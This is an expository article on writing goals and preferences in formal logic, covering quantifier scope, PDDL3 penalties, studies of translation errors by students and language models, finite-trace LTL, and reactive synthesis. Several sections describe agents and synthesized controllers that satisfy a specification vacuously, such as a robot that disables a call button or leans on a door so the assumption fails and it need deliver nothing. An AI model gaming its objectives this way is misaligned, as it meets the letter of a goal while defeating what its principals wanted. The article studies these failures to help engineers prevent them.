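Removing an unhappy person no longer helps, because that person stays in the antecedent. But any natural death before the later date now violates the goal, and the formula places no condition on people born in the meantime. Adding "everyone who is human later is happy later" covers them, though the agent could satisfy that part by preventing births. Whether that would be objectionable is an ethical question.

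An existence clause can also do harm. Suppose the hospital wants every injured patient to see a doctor. If someone adds "and there is an injured patient" to guard against vacuous truth, the goal now requires an injury. As with the rule about deserters, the best outcome is that no one belongs to the class. So a program can't safely add the clause to every "for all", because the clause belongs only where the author wants the class to have members.

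### One violation or ten

The formulas so far are either true or false. An agent that can't satisfy all of its preferences also needs to know how much each failure matters, and the position of a quantifier changes the number that measures this.

PDDL3 is a language for describing planning problems, in which a program called a planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed it for the 2006 International Planning Competition. An author can mark a condition as a preference, which a plan may violate with a penalty. The author names each preference, and *is-violated* counts how many preferences with a given name the plan fails to satisfy. The author can then ask the planner to minimise a quantity that includes this count.

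Suppose there are ten deliveries to make. The author can put the "for all" outside the preference:

`(forall (?d - delivery) (preference done (delivered ?d)))`

This creates ten preferences with the same name, one for each delivery, so a plan that misses three deliveries has three violations. Or the author can put it inside:

`(preference done (forall (?d - delivery) (delivered ?d)))`

This creates one preference, that all the deliveries arrive. A plan that misses three deliveries and a plan that misses all ten each have one violation.

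Suppose each delivery uses 3 units of fuel. In the outside version, the penalty is 5 for each violation. In the inside version, the penalty is 50 for the single violation, so delivering nothing has the same total penalty in both.

| Deliveries made | Cost with "for all" outside | Cost with "for all" inside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| 9 | 27 + 5 = 32 | 27 + 50 = 77 |
| 0 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 |

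The two versions recommend the same plan as long as all ten deliveries are possible, so a test with open roads would not reveal the difference. If a closed road makes one delivery impossible, the planner with the outside version makes the other nine, at a cost of 32. The planner with the inside version makes none, because the 50 is added either way and nine deliveries would only use fuel.

Moving the "for all" inside is sometimes right. For example, if the ten parcels are the parts of one hospital bed, nine of them are useless without the tenth. But the author then also has to raise the penalty. If it stays at 5, a plan that delivers nothing totals 5 and a plan that delivers everything totals 30, so the planner returns a plan that stays at the depot even when every road is open.

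### What students get wrong

The largest body of evidence on mistakes in translating English into logic comes from teaching. The Grade Grinder is an online program that marks exercises from the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic*. It accepts any formula that a theorem prover can show is equivalent to the model answer, so it doesn't penalise unusual but correct translations. Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale (2011), in *Student Translations of Natural Language into Logic*, released more than 4.5 million of these translations, covering 275 sentences, from 55,000 students in almost 50 countries. Over 604,000 of them, or about 13%, are wrong. Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox (2012), in *Using edit distance to analyse errors in a natural language to logic*, found a similar error rate of about 12% in 2.3 million translations into propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers.

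The most detailed figures on the kinds of error come from an earlier pilot study by Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues (2008). *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* covers one moderately difficult exercise, in which students translate twenty sentences about blocks on a board. Students submitted it more than 74,000 times between 2000 and 2007, and 57% of the submissions had at least one mistake, though only roughly one in ten of all the sentences was translated wrongly (148,681 in total). The researchers read 296 wrong answers to one sentence, defined 45 error types, and wrote a program to sort the rest, which classified about 85% of them.

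| Mistake | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Antecedent and consequent swapped | 25.9% |
| "If and only if" written for "if" | 18.1% |
| "If" written for "if and only if" | 11.7% |
| Scope errors (two categories combined) | 10.4% |
| Negation errors | 9.2% |
| "And" written for "if" | 3.3% |
| "If" written for "and" | 2.2% |

Swapping the two halves of a conditional is the most common mistake in writing preferences, and among the worst. "If a patient calls, come" becomes "if you come, a patient has called", which a robot that never moves satisfies however many patients call. Writing "if and only if" is a less serious mistake. It keeps the original requirement and adds that the robot must not come unless a patient has called, and someone will probably notice when the robot breaks the added requirement.

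The wording of a sentence strongly affects how students translate it. They used "if and only if" in 12% of the answers the researchers analysed for "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d", but in 58% for "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b", whose translation has the same form. Students also tend to keep the order of the English. Swapped conditionals made up 66% of the answers for sentences whose translation has to reverse that order, against 43% for sentences where it doesn't.

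This exercise has no quantifiers, so its scope errors concern connectives, and the table can't show how often students write ∃x(P → Q). Connective mistakes may be more common in sentences with quantifiers. "Some nurse is awake" contains neither "and" nor "if", so the student has to supply the connective.

In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such patterns. They asked a language model to propose small repairs that turn wrong formulas into right ones, then used a program to test each repair against the data. For propositional logic, the repairs account for 84% of 6,106 wrong answers, and the reversed "only if" is again a frequent mistake. For a temporal logic, the repairs account for only 36% of 7,210 wrong answers, so mistakes about time seem to follow fewer simple patterns.

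### What language models get wrong

Translating sentences into logic is a separate skill from reasoning. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) found that conventional chat models were good at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises but much weaker at translating the premises into first-order logic. Models trained to reason step by step did well at both.

Brunello and colleagues tested four models on 159 sentences from the Grade Grinder. They gave the models the vocabulary and used a solver to check whether each answer was equivalent to the correct one. o3-mini got 94% right and the others 84% or 85%. On 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, o3-mini got 80% right and the others between 72% and 74%. The FOLIO sentences weren't obviously harder, so the researchers looked at 302 of them on which both o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had failed in every run. In 93 of these, the mistake was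 in FOLIO's formula.

A fuller audit found that this was only a small part of the problem. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, had two reviewers with training in logic go through 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. They judged the reference formula wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. Some of the FOLIO items are whole stories of about six sentences, in which one slip spoils the item, so the rate per sentence is nearer 18%. Most of the mistakes were in well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, and quantifier scope was one of the recurring causes. After the corrections, the measured accuracy of all three models they tested rose:

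| Model | FOLIO, before and after | MALLS, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% → 74.2% | 66.0% → 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% → 58.5% | 52.1% → 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% → 61.5% | 49.0% → 68.0% |

Even the corrected scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because many of the sentences are ambiguous. The reviewers flagged 51% of the MALLS sentences as ambiguous, including ones of the form "a C has property P", which can mean every C or one particular C. Gemma scored 93.9% on the unambiguous MALLS sentences.

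One score that MALLS's creators used cannot detect a wrong quantifier. It replaces each predicate with a single true-or-false value and compares truth tables, which discards the quantifiers, as Brunello and colleagues point out in their 2025 study. A formula that begins with ∃x therefore gets a perfect score when compared with an otherwise identical formula that begins with ∀x.

Kim and colleagues come closest to a rate for quantifier errors alone. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 reasoning problems to formalize and prove. Among the runs in which a model did both in a single step, 124 ended in a valid proof of a wrong answer. Another model, acting as judge, attributed 29 of these to an unfaithful translation. Four of the 29 had the wrong quantifier, while 11 added common knowledge that the premises didn't contain. These numbers are small, and when the researchers checked 50 of the judge's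 verdicts by hand, they found six errors that it had missed.

When the models formalized first and proved afterwards, their choice of quantifier also varied from run to run. The premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was formalized with ∃x in one run and ∀x in another. With three people, each of whom may do both, the first version admits 63 of 64 situations and the second admits 27. Because the sentence is an assumption, the stronger formula is the dangerous one. A prover that starts from "everyone advertises or offers discounts" can draw conclusions about people the premise doesn't cover. In a specification, the formula that admits too much is usually the more dangerous one.

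The models in these studies are small or at least a year old, and the best models of late 2026 probably make fewer such mistakes. Longer sentences are still harder to translate correctly, at least for small models. Clark and Katz tested three models, each with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, on sentences built to need seven to ten predicates. Of the 3,000 translations, 23% matched the reference, compared with 66% to 74% on three collections of simpler sentences.

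Some of the remedies don't address quantifiers. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, build each formula as a tree, one clause at a time, and 99% of the results are grammatical. But this doesn't rule out mistakes like ∃x(P → Q), which is also grammatical. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, have a language model check each quantifier against world knowledge, which should catch an axiom like "all animals are mammals". This check is less useful for preferences than for statements of fact, because "every patient who calls gets an answer" may well be false today, and that may be why the hospital wrote it down.

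Asking a model whether a formula matches its sentence works well for short sentences but badly for long ones. Clark and Katz made single edits to correct formulas, such as swapping a quantifier or deleting an antecedent. On short sentences, the best judge rejected 97.8% of the altered formulas. On long sentences, it rejected only 49.9% of the formulas with a single error, while accepting nearly all the correct ones.

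Their own grammar-based program classified every one of those long pairs correctly, though it covers only a limited fragment of English. But it accepts any reading the grammar permits. When they ran it on the models' translations, it accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P" five times. For a sentence such as "some alarm is not working", that reading is grammatically possible, but hardly anyone would intend it. That reading would also be true of a building with no alarms.

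When a sentence has two readings, someone has to ask its author which one they meant. The author may not be able to read either formula, but can more easily judge a situation in which one is true and the other false. For example, if the factory manager is asked whether it would be acceptable for each supervisor to hold the key to just one robot, a "no" settles the order of the quantifiers.

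## Temporal operators as quantifiers over moments

The factory manager's rule quantifies over robots and supervisors. Most preferences also quantify over time, though in LTL these quantifiers are implicit in the operators. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) define G with an explicit ∀ and F with an explicit ∃ in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Until uses both quantifiers, since p U q holds if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before that one.

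People therefore make the same mistakes about moments that they make about nurses and supervisors. We can count the effects of these mistakes using runs of the hospital robot that last three moments. At each moment, a patient may or may not call and the robot may or may not be at the bedside, so there are 64 possible runs.

| Formula | Runs it admits, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| G(call → F come) | 43 |
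| the same without G: call → F come | 60 |
| G(call → come) | 27 |
| F(call → come) | 63 |

### Leaving out "always"

A formula with no temporal operator in front is evaluated only at the first moment, however long the run. Without its G, the hospital's instruction means that if a patient is calling when the robot starts up, the robot comes then or later. If nobody is calling at that moment, the antecedent is false and the formula is vacuously true, whatever happens afterwards. One of the 17 runs that the shorter formula wrongly admits has no call at the first moment, a call at the second, and no visit.

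F(call → come) puts the conditional under an existential quantifier, as in ∃x(Nurse(x) → Awake(x)). A writer might produce it by moving "eventually" to the front of "if a patient calls, the robot eventually comes". A single moment without a call makes it true. Among runs of three moments, it excludes only the one in which a patient calls at every moment and the robot never comes.

An unintended moment can also satisfy an F. Suppose a robot must give a drug exactly once, and somebody writes F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose), meaning "there is a dose with no dose after it". A robot that gives ten doses and then stops satisfies this, because the tenth dose has none after it. The writer also has to rule out earlier doses, as in ¬dose U (dose ∧ X G ¬dose). When Greenman and colleagues asked people to express in a formula that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people gave an answer with this fault, some of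 them at a research symposium on temporal logic.

### Again and again, or for good

The order of quantifiers also matters for moments in time. GF docked means that for every moment there is a moment, then or later, at which the robot is on its charger, so it never leaves the charger for good. FG docked means that there is a moment from which the robot is always on its charger. As with the supervisors, the version that begins with "there is" is stronger. A robot that docks only at every tenth step satisfies GF docked but not FG docked, while a robot that parks on its charger on the second day and never moves again satisfies both.

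Confusing FG with GF can do damage in either direction. If a hospital wants its robot to charge regularly but writes FG docked, the robot must eventually dock and never leave. If it wants a faulty alarm to fall silent for good but writes GF silent, the alarm can still go off every night forever, as long as it pauses in between.

GF can also make another part of a formula irrelevant, because GF q has the same truth value at every moment of a run. If q recurs forever from the tenth moment on, for example, it also recurs forever from the first. This makes p U GF q equivalent to GF q. The until requires GF q to hold at some moment and p to hold at every moment before it. If GF q holds at any moment, it holds at the first, and no moments come before the first, so p never has to hold.

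*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLTL-Bench, a collection of English sentences paired with LTL formulas. The benchmark counts a formula of this form as a correct translation of a sentence that asks for photographs of a motorcycle to continue until a traffic light turns red infinitely often. A run with no photographs satisfies the formula, provided the light keeps turning red.

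### Deadlines

Suppose a patient called an hour ago and the robot still hasn't come. The run so far does not break G(call → F come), because the robot might come at the next moment. Any finite record can be extended to a complete run that satisfies the formula, by adding one visit and then no more calls. A monitor, a program that watches a running system for breaches, can therefore never report a breach of this formula. It can't report success either, since a later call might go unanswered.

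It can at most flag a call as outstanding. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) calls a constraint "pending" if ending the run now would violate it.

The usual remedy is a bound. The planning language PDDL3 has a constraint for this, *always-within*, which De Giacomo and colleagues translate into nested "next" operators. With a limit of three steps, the instruction becomes

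G(call → (come ∨ X come ∨ XX come ∨ XXX come))

If the robot is absent when it is called and for the next three steps, the monitor can report a breach at the third step.

With one step per second and a five-minute limit, the formula has 301 alternatives and, written out in full, 45,150 X's. Nesting the alternatives as come ∨ X(come ∨ X(…)) reduces the count to 300 X's, though hardly anyone could proofread the result. The monitor also has to track how long the oldest unanswered call has waited, which takes about 300 internal states instead of two. And because the limit is in steps, if an engineer later makes the robot take two steps per second, the deadline shrinks without warning to two and a half minutes.

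Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities in continuous time, avoids the long formula by attaching the time limit to the operator, as in F[0,300] come. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and if it is too short, no robot can meet it when patients at opposite ends of the building call at once.

### Runs that end

Learning agents usually practise in episodes that stop after a set number of steps, so Bacchiani chose LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. It has the same symbols as LTL, but G and F range only over the moments up to the last one. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that LTLf can express less than one might expect.

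For the hospital's instruction, this helps. The end of the run is now a deadline, and a call still unanswered at that point is a breach. Other formulas change their meaning in less welcome ways:

| Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace |
|---|---|---|
| GF docked | the robot docks again and again | the robot is docked at the last step |
| FG docked | from some point on, the robot stays docked | the robot is docked at the last step |
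| G(alarm → X beep) | a beep follows each alarm one step later | the same, and there is no alarm at the last step |
| G(round → X(¬round ∧ X round)) | once the robot starts its rounds, it makes one every second step | the robot never makes a round |

In a finite run, GF docked and FG docked are equivalent because each holds exactly when the robot is docked at the last step. GF docked requires the robot to be docked now or later at every moment. At the last step, "now or later" can only mean now, so the robot must be docked then, which also satisfies the requirement at every earlier moment. FG docked requires a stretch of being docked that lasts until the end. Any such stretch includes the last step, and the last step alone counts as one. GF docked therefore doesn't require the robot to keep returning to the charger, only to finish there.

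If an alarm sounds at the last step of a run, whether it breaks the rule depends on which "next" the formula uses. The ordinary X is a strong next, which is always false at the last step, so the alarm breaks the rule even though the robot has no step left in which to beep. A weak next is always true at the last step, so the alarm is allowed. Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, study a third convention, common in planning, which repeats the final state forever, so the alarm is allowed only if the robot is already beeping.

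Weak next is sometimes the wrong repair. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula describing a light that is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates after that. Nine answers used weak next or otherwise failed to require a second state, so they accepted runs that were too short.

The formula in the table's last row requires each round to have another round two steps later. The last round of a finite run has no successor, so only runs without any rounds satisfy the formula. Seven answers in Greenman and colleagues' data missed this in a formula of the same form about a red light.

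De Giacomo and colleagues give an example that works as a patrol order. If a means that the robot is in ward A and b that it is in ward B, the formula is

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

The robot must visit A, follow every visit to one ward with a visit to the other, and never be in both at once. It can do this on an infinite trace by going back and forth forever, but not on a finite trace, which has a last moment at which the robot is in either ward. If it is in A at that moment, it must be in B then or later, but it can't be in both wards at once, and there are no later visits. The same argument applies if it is in B. If the author drops the clause F a, which requires the visit to A, the formula becomes satisfiable on finite traces, but only by a robot that enters neither ward.

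These surprises matter because people often copy formulas from one setting to the other. The standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, come from a catalogue written for infinite traces, and De Giacomo and colleagues found that researchers had wrongly assumed the difference didn't matter. They call a formula "insensitive to infiniteness" if its truth value on every finite run stays the same when the run is extended with an endless series of "end" steps, at which every other proposition is false. Ordinary LTL software can test for this property.

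By their account, 17 of DECLARE's 18 patterns pass, including G(a → F b), the form of the hospital's instruction. The exception is a pattern meant to say that task b never comes directly after task a. In its natural form, G(a → X ¬b), the strong next also forbids a as the last task of the process, which the published descriptions of the pattern do not mention. A weak next removes the problem. (De Giacomo and colleagues print the pattern with "if and only if" instead of "if". Read literally, this would add a requirement that b follow every step without a, so the connective looks like a slip.)

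GF docked correctly fails the test, because a robot that is docked at the last step never docks again during the "end" steps. But the impossible patrol order passes, because the test compares a finite run with the same run followed by nothing, and neither contains the endless patrol the author intended. An author who copies a formula should also check that some finite run satisfies it, and that the run does what the formula was meant to require.

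*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) instead keeps infinite runs and applies finite-trace formulas to their finite prefixes. A specification writer can require a formula to hold for every prefix, for some prefix, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. Requiring "docked at the last step" for infinitely many prefixes gives GF docked, and requiring it for all but finitely many gives FG docked, which restores the distinction between the two.

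### How often people get it wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-year study of how well people understand LTL. The study began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for each other and answered them, which produced a draft list of misconceptions. The next three rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers (22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods) and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the questions concerned a panel with three coloured lights.

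| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was the hardest task, and it is the one that matters most for stating preferences. Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong formulas by type of error, and one answer could contain several:

| Error in writing a formula | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
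|---|---|---|---|
| G left out, or sometimes added | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Too weak in some other way | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| F, G or U misused or swapped | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Right condition, wrong moment | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| F left out or added | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Every question had at least one answer with a missing G. The two most common types of error usually make a formula accept too much, so they are also the least likely to produce a counterexample in a check.

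Readers make the reverse mistake of adding a G that isn't there. The formula red → XXX red has no G, so it concerns only the first moment, but 16 answers across the three rounds added an "always" or a similar unstated condition. If the author forgets the G and the reviewer reads it back in, they will agree on a meaning that the formula doesn't have. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 also wrongly thought that p U q could be satisfied without q ever happening. On that reading, closed U arrived would be true if a drug drawer stayed closed and the robot never arrived.

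Even the study contains a slip of this kind, since it describes the common wrong answer G(red) U ¬red as unsatisfiable. The formula is true whenever the red light is off at the first moment. The until is then satisfied at once, and the requirement on all earlier moments is vacuously true because there are none.

The questions were short, and the participants couldn't check their formulas with the usual tools. But real specifications are longer, and a tool can't reveal a mistake that appears in both the system and the formula.

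The follow-up on finite traces collected over 3,000 responses in five surveys of four groups, and writing formulas was again the hardest task in every survey. Students on a British course on finite-trace logic got 21% of the formulas wrong in one year and 25% in the next. Specialists at a symposium got 34% wrong, though many of them were short of time and their questions differed slightly. Beginners on an American course got 66% wrong before their lecture on LTL and 63% wrong on a harder set afterwards. Among the groups tested on finite traces, the most frequent error that Greenman and colleagues could identify was misjudging how many steps a formula requires, with 31 cases. In six answers, people tried to express "green is on in the final state" in ordinary LTL, which has no final state, by writing FG green.

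### Translation by language models

Language models can now write the formulas instead, and published accuracies range from under 10% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the sentences and the models. But the scores also measure different things, and some can't detect a formula that is too weak.

Under the strictest common score, a translation is correct only if the model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, used this score on 5,900 sentences. They generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% correctly, GPT-5.5 62.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.5%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex.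 Newer models may do better, and a hospital would not ask for formulas as odd as these random ones. But on robot instructions built from the same formulas, Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4% correctly, because it also had to match phrases to the right propositions.

This score counts a missing G as an error, but it also counts a formula that is too strong as one. The software could tell them apart, since *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes the equivalence test as two checks. One checks whether some run satisfies the reference but not the model's formula, and the other checks whether some run satisfies the model's formula but not the reference. If only the second kind of run exists, the model's formula is too weak. A single percentage for equivalence doesn't show how many errors are of this kind.

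The score also depends on the reference formula, and references differ on whether to include the G that people most often omit. In VLTL-Bench, the reference formula for a sentence of the form "If p holds and q holds next, then r holds in the step after that" begins with G. Bayat and colleagues' example prompt translates "If p holds, then from that point on q must always hold" as p → G q, with no G in front. A model that consistently follows one convention will lose marks under the other. This may be one reason why Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got only 69% and 74% on VLTL-Bench's short templates, on which English and colleagues report 100% for a small model trained for the task. *GinSign* (2025) similarly reports 95–100% on such data for trained translators and about 42% for a system that relies on prompting.

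Other scores are much weaker tests of a formula. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), one version of a system built on the small model Mistral-7B produced valid syntax 92.8% of the time and the right meaning 38.5% of the time. Quansah and Bonnah's own system also checks that each formula is satisfiable and non-trivial, meaning that some runs satisfy it and others don't. About 86% of its outputs pass, but only 28% are equivalent to the reference, so more than half of all outputs pass both checks with the wrong meaning. F(call → come) would pass too, since it excludes a run in which patients call at every moment and the robot never comes.

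During training, the same system is rewarded for formulas that parse, pass these two checks and need little repair. The reward does not compare the formula with the sentence. Quansah and Bonnah still found that this stage improved equivalence by over 30% in relative terms, perhaps because most of the remaining errors in a model already trained on correct pairs are malformed formulas.

English and colleagues propose testing formulas on runs. Each item in VLTL-Bench comes with one run that satisfies the reference formula and one that violates it, and a translation passes if it classifies both correctly. They suggest that this test can replace comparison with a reference formula. In their data, the two methods give nearly the same scores. For the best system, the scores are identical on two of the three datasets and 0.7 points apart on the third. But most of that system's errors came from attaching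 the wrong propositions, which almost any run will expose. A formula that is too weak can still pass. If the violating run has an unanswered call at its first moment, it violates the instruction even without the G, so a translation that omits the G passes. To catch this mistake, the run would need to have no call at its first moment and an unanswered call later.

Human graders can judge meaning directly. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, then graded all 450 formulas by hand. Their checklist was designed to catch a missing G, since it covered the scope of each temporal operator, including whether a condition should hold always or only after a trigger. They conclude that current models are becoming useful assistants for this work.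 Several researchers in the 2022 study mentally supplied a missing G, and graders who do the same will overlook the error.

When researchers break down translation errors, time is the main difficulty. *FVRuleLearner* (2026) examined translations of English into assertions about computer chips and traced over 80% of the mismatches to temporal operators. Between 50% and 64% involved the two forms of implication, which differ in whether the consequent must hold in the same clock cycle or the next. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o left out an F that a requirement only implied, so the formula demanded an output immediately instead of eventually. That makes the formula too strong, and a system that needs time to respond will violate it, which exposes the mistake. STL allows more errors because the translator must also get thresholds and physical units right.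 According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most research on translation has dealt with simpler logics that don't need them.

Bayat and colleagues end their procedure by asking the user to confirm the formula. Fixed rules translate it back into English, with "always" for every G, and the user approves the sentence before the software builds a controller. If the formula lacks a G, the sentence lacks an "always", but the user has to notice this. "If a patient calls, eventually the robot comes" sounds right to almost anyone. As with the factory manager, it would be safer to show the user a run that the formula accepts, such as one where no one calls at the start and a call a minute later goes unanswered.

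## Conditions that the agent itself can make false

The robot that disabled the call button satisfied the hospital's instruction by preventing any calls. An engineer designing a robot by hand is unlikely to build that one. But a program that searches for any robot satisfying the formula may well return it, because it satisfies the formula just as well as a robot that comes when patients call. Learning agents can find similar solutions by trial and error, but the logic is easier to see in two cases that involve no learning. In one, software builds a controller directly from a conditional specification. In the other, an agent decides what to do by proving conditionals about its own choice.

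### Holding the door shut

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a temporal specification. An engineer writes assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system, and the software looks for a controller that makes "assumptions → guarantees" true. It treats the task as a game in which the environment moves and the controller responds at each step. The controller wins if the conditional holds over the whole run. The specification is realizable if some controller can win whatever the environment does.

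Suppose a robot has to carry parcels through a door that only the staff can open. The robot can lean on the door, and while it does, the staff can't open it. The assumptions are

G(lean → X ¬open) ∧ GF open

so a door that the robot leans on is shut at the next step, and the door is open again and again. The guarantees are

G(deliver → open) ∧ GF deliver

so the robot delivers only through an open door, and it delivers again and again. A run can go in several ways:

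| What happens | Door open again and again | Parcels delivered again and again | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff keep opening the door and the robot delivers | yes | yes | true |
| The staff stop opening the door while the robot waits | no | no | true |
| The robot leans on the door forever | no | no | true |
| The staff keep opening the door and the robot ignores it | yes | no | false |

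A robot that waits for the door and delivers whenever it opens can only produce the first two rows, so it wins. A robot that leans on the door forever always produces the third row, so it also wins, even though it delivers nothing. The two assumptions are consistent, and the staff are willing to satisfy both, but the robot can prevent them from doing so by leaning on the door.

Dropping the assumption that the door keeps opening would make the specification unrealizable, because no robot could satisfy it if the staff never opened the door. Replacing → with ∧ would do the same, because the robot would then have to guarantee that the staff keep opening the door.

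Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that real tools regularly produce controllers like the one that leans on the door, and give an example from a synthesizer called slugs. A robot in a maze of six cells must keep visiting two opposite corners, and a second robot can block the middle passage on its route. The assumption is that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, so it can't stay in the passage forever. If the second robot doesn't set off immediately, the controller from slugs parks its own robot in the passage permanently. If the second robot gets through first, the controller sends its robot to a corner that the second robot has to revisit, and leaves it there.

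Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, saw this happen on a physical robot. They had assumed that the station sensor's reading stays the same while the forklift stands still, and that a forklift that drives forward eventually leaves the station. In some runs, the forklift drove forward at a station, was still there one step later, and then stopped for good. This made the second assumption false, so the forklift no longer had to deliver anything.

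To find the reason, Maoz and Ringert had their tool label every move of the controller as satisfying a recurring requirement, working towards one, or preventing the environment from satisfying one of the recurring requirements assumed of it. Falsifying assumptions is thus a normal part of how the algorithm wins. Maoz and Ringert could trace the fault because this controller had only 80 states, but later ones had thousands and were too large to read.

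Assumptions can also fail without any action by the controller, with similar consequences. The forklift's specification assumed at most two low obstacles between stations, and its guarantees applied only while its assumptions held. When an unsteady distance sensor reported more than two, the forklift kept driving forward and no longer stopped for obstacles.

### The form that tools accept

Synthesis from an arbitrary LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Most practical tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language of this kind, lists three sorts of constraint, each of which can be an assumption or a guarantee:

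- initial constraints, which concern only the first state;
- safety constraints, of the form G(…), which concern each state and the one after it;
- liveness constraints, of the form GF(…), which must hold again and again.

The door specification already has this form. G(call → F come) doesn't, but an engineer can put it in this form by adding a variable that records whether a call is still unanswered and requiring that variable to be false infinitely often. Maoz and Ringert have templates of this kind for 52 of the 55 patterns in a standard catalogue.

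In the worst case, GR(1) synthesis takes time proportional to nmN², where n and m are the numbers of liveness assumptions and guarantees, and N is the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles N, which quadruples the bound. In practice the algorithm is often fast. The first version of the forklift specification had 23 yes-or-no variables, 12 of them added by the templates. An ordinary laptop checked realizability in 0.2 seconds and built a controller with 3,412 states in another 1.8 seconds.

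A GR(1) specification read as a plain conditional would allow even worse behaviour than leaning on the door. A robot that planned to block the door later could ram a parcel through it while it was shut, because the later blocking would make the whole conditional true. Slugs and Spectra use a stricter reading, under which the controller must respect its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has respected its safety assumptions. According to Tel Aviv University's guide to Spectra, controllers built this way usually make a better attempt to meet the guarantees. The stricter reading forbids ramming the door but still permits leaning on it, because leaning breaks no safety guarantee and falsifies only the liveness assumption.

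### Assumptions that the system cannot break

One remedy is to choose better assumptions. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) compute an assumption that makes an unrealizable specification realizable. The assumption must constrain only the environment and should be as weak as possible. Their algorithm first forbids a smallest possible set of the environment's moves. It then requires the environment to be fair about some of the remaining moves, which means that if the environment can make such a move infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often.

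For the door, such a fairness assumption would be GF ¬lean → GF open, meaning that if the robot leaves the door free again and again, the staff open it again and again. A robot that leans forever now makes the assumption vacuously true instead of false. This helps the engineer, because the robot then has to deliver parcels and can't.

The difficult part is finding the assumption. Chatterjee and his co-authors show that finding the smallest set of moves that need a fairness requirement is computationally hard, so they settle for a set from which no single move can be dropped.

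Engineers who write their own assumptions can instead test whether the system can break them. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli called an environment "well-separated" if the system can never force it to violate its assumptions, and in 2010 they proposed a modified game to check this. The game keeps the assumptions but replaces all the guarantees with a single liveness guarantee that nothing can satisfy, GF false, so the system can win only by making the assumptions fail. If it can do so from even one state that the environment allows it to reach, the specification is not well-separated.

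In the door example, the robot still wins the modified game by leaning, so the check reports a fault. One repair that fits the GR(1) form is to change the assumption to GF(open ∨ lean), which requires the staff to open the door again and again unless the robot keeps leaning on it. The robot can't make this assumption false. If it keeps leaning, the assumption is true, and if it stops leaning for good, the staff can open the door.

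Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, automated the check, ran it on 79 specifications, and found that a lack of well-separation is common. Their tool also finds a core, a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the fault. In an example from the Spectra guide, two of a specification's five assumptions about a vehicle form the core: the vehicle is at a station again and again, and its position doesn't change while the motor is off. A controller can break the first assumption by switching the motor off between stations.

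The check takes about as much computation as one more run of the realizability test, since it solves a GR(1) game over the same states. Finding a core takes longer because the tool has to repeat the check on many subsets of the assumptions. The results can also be hard to use. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students who wrote 88 specifications in Spectra over a semester. One team asked the tool how a controller could break their assumptions and got a strategy with more than 150 states, which they found impossible to follow.

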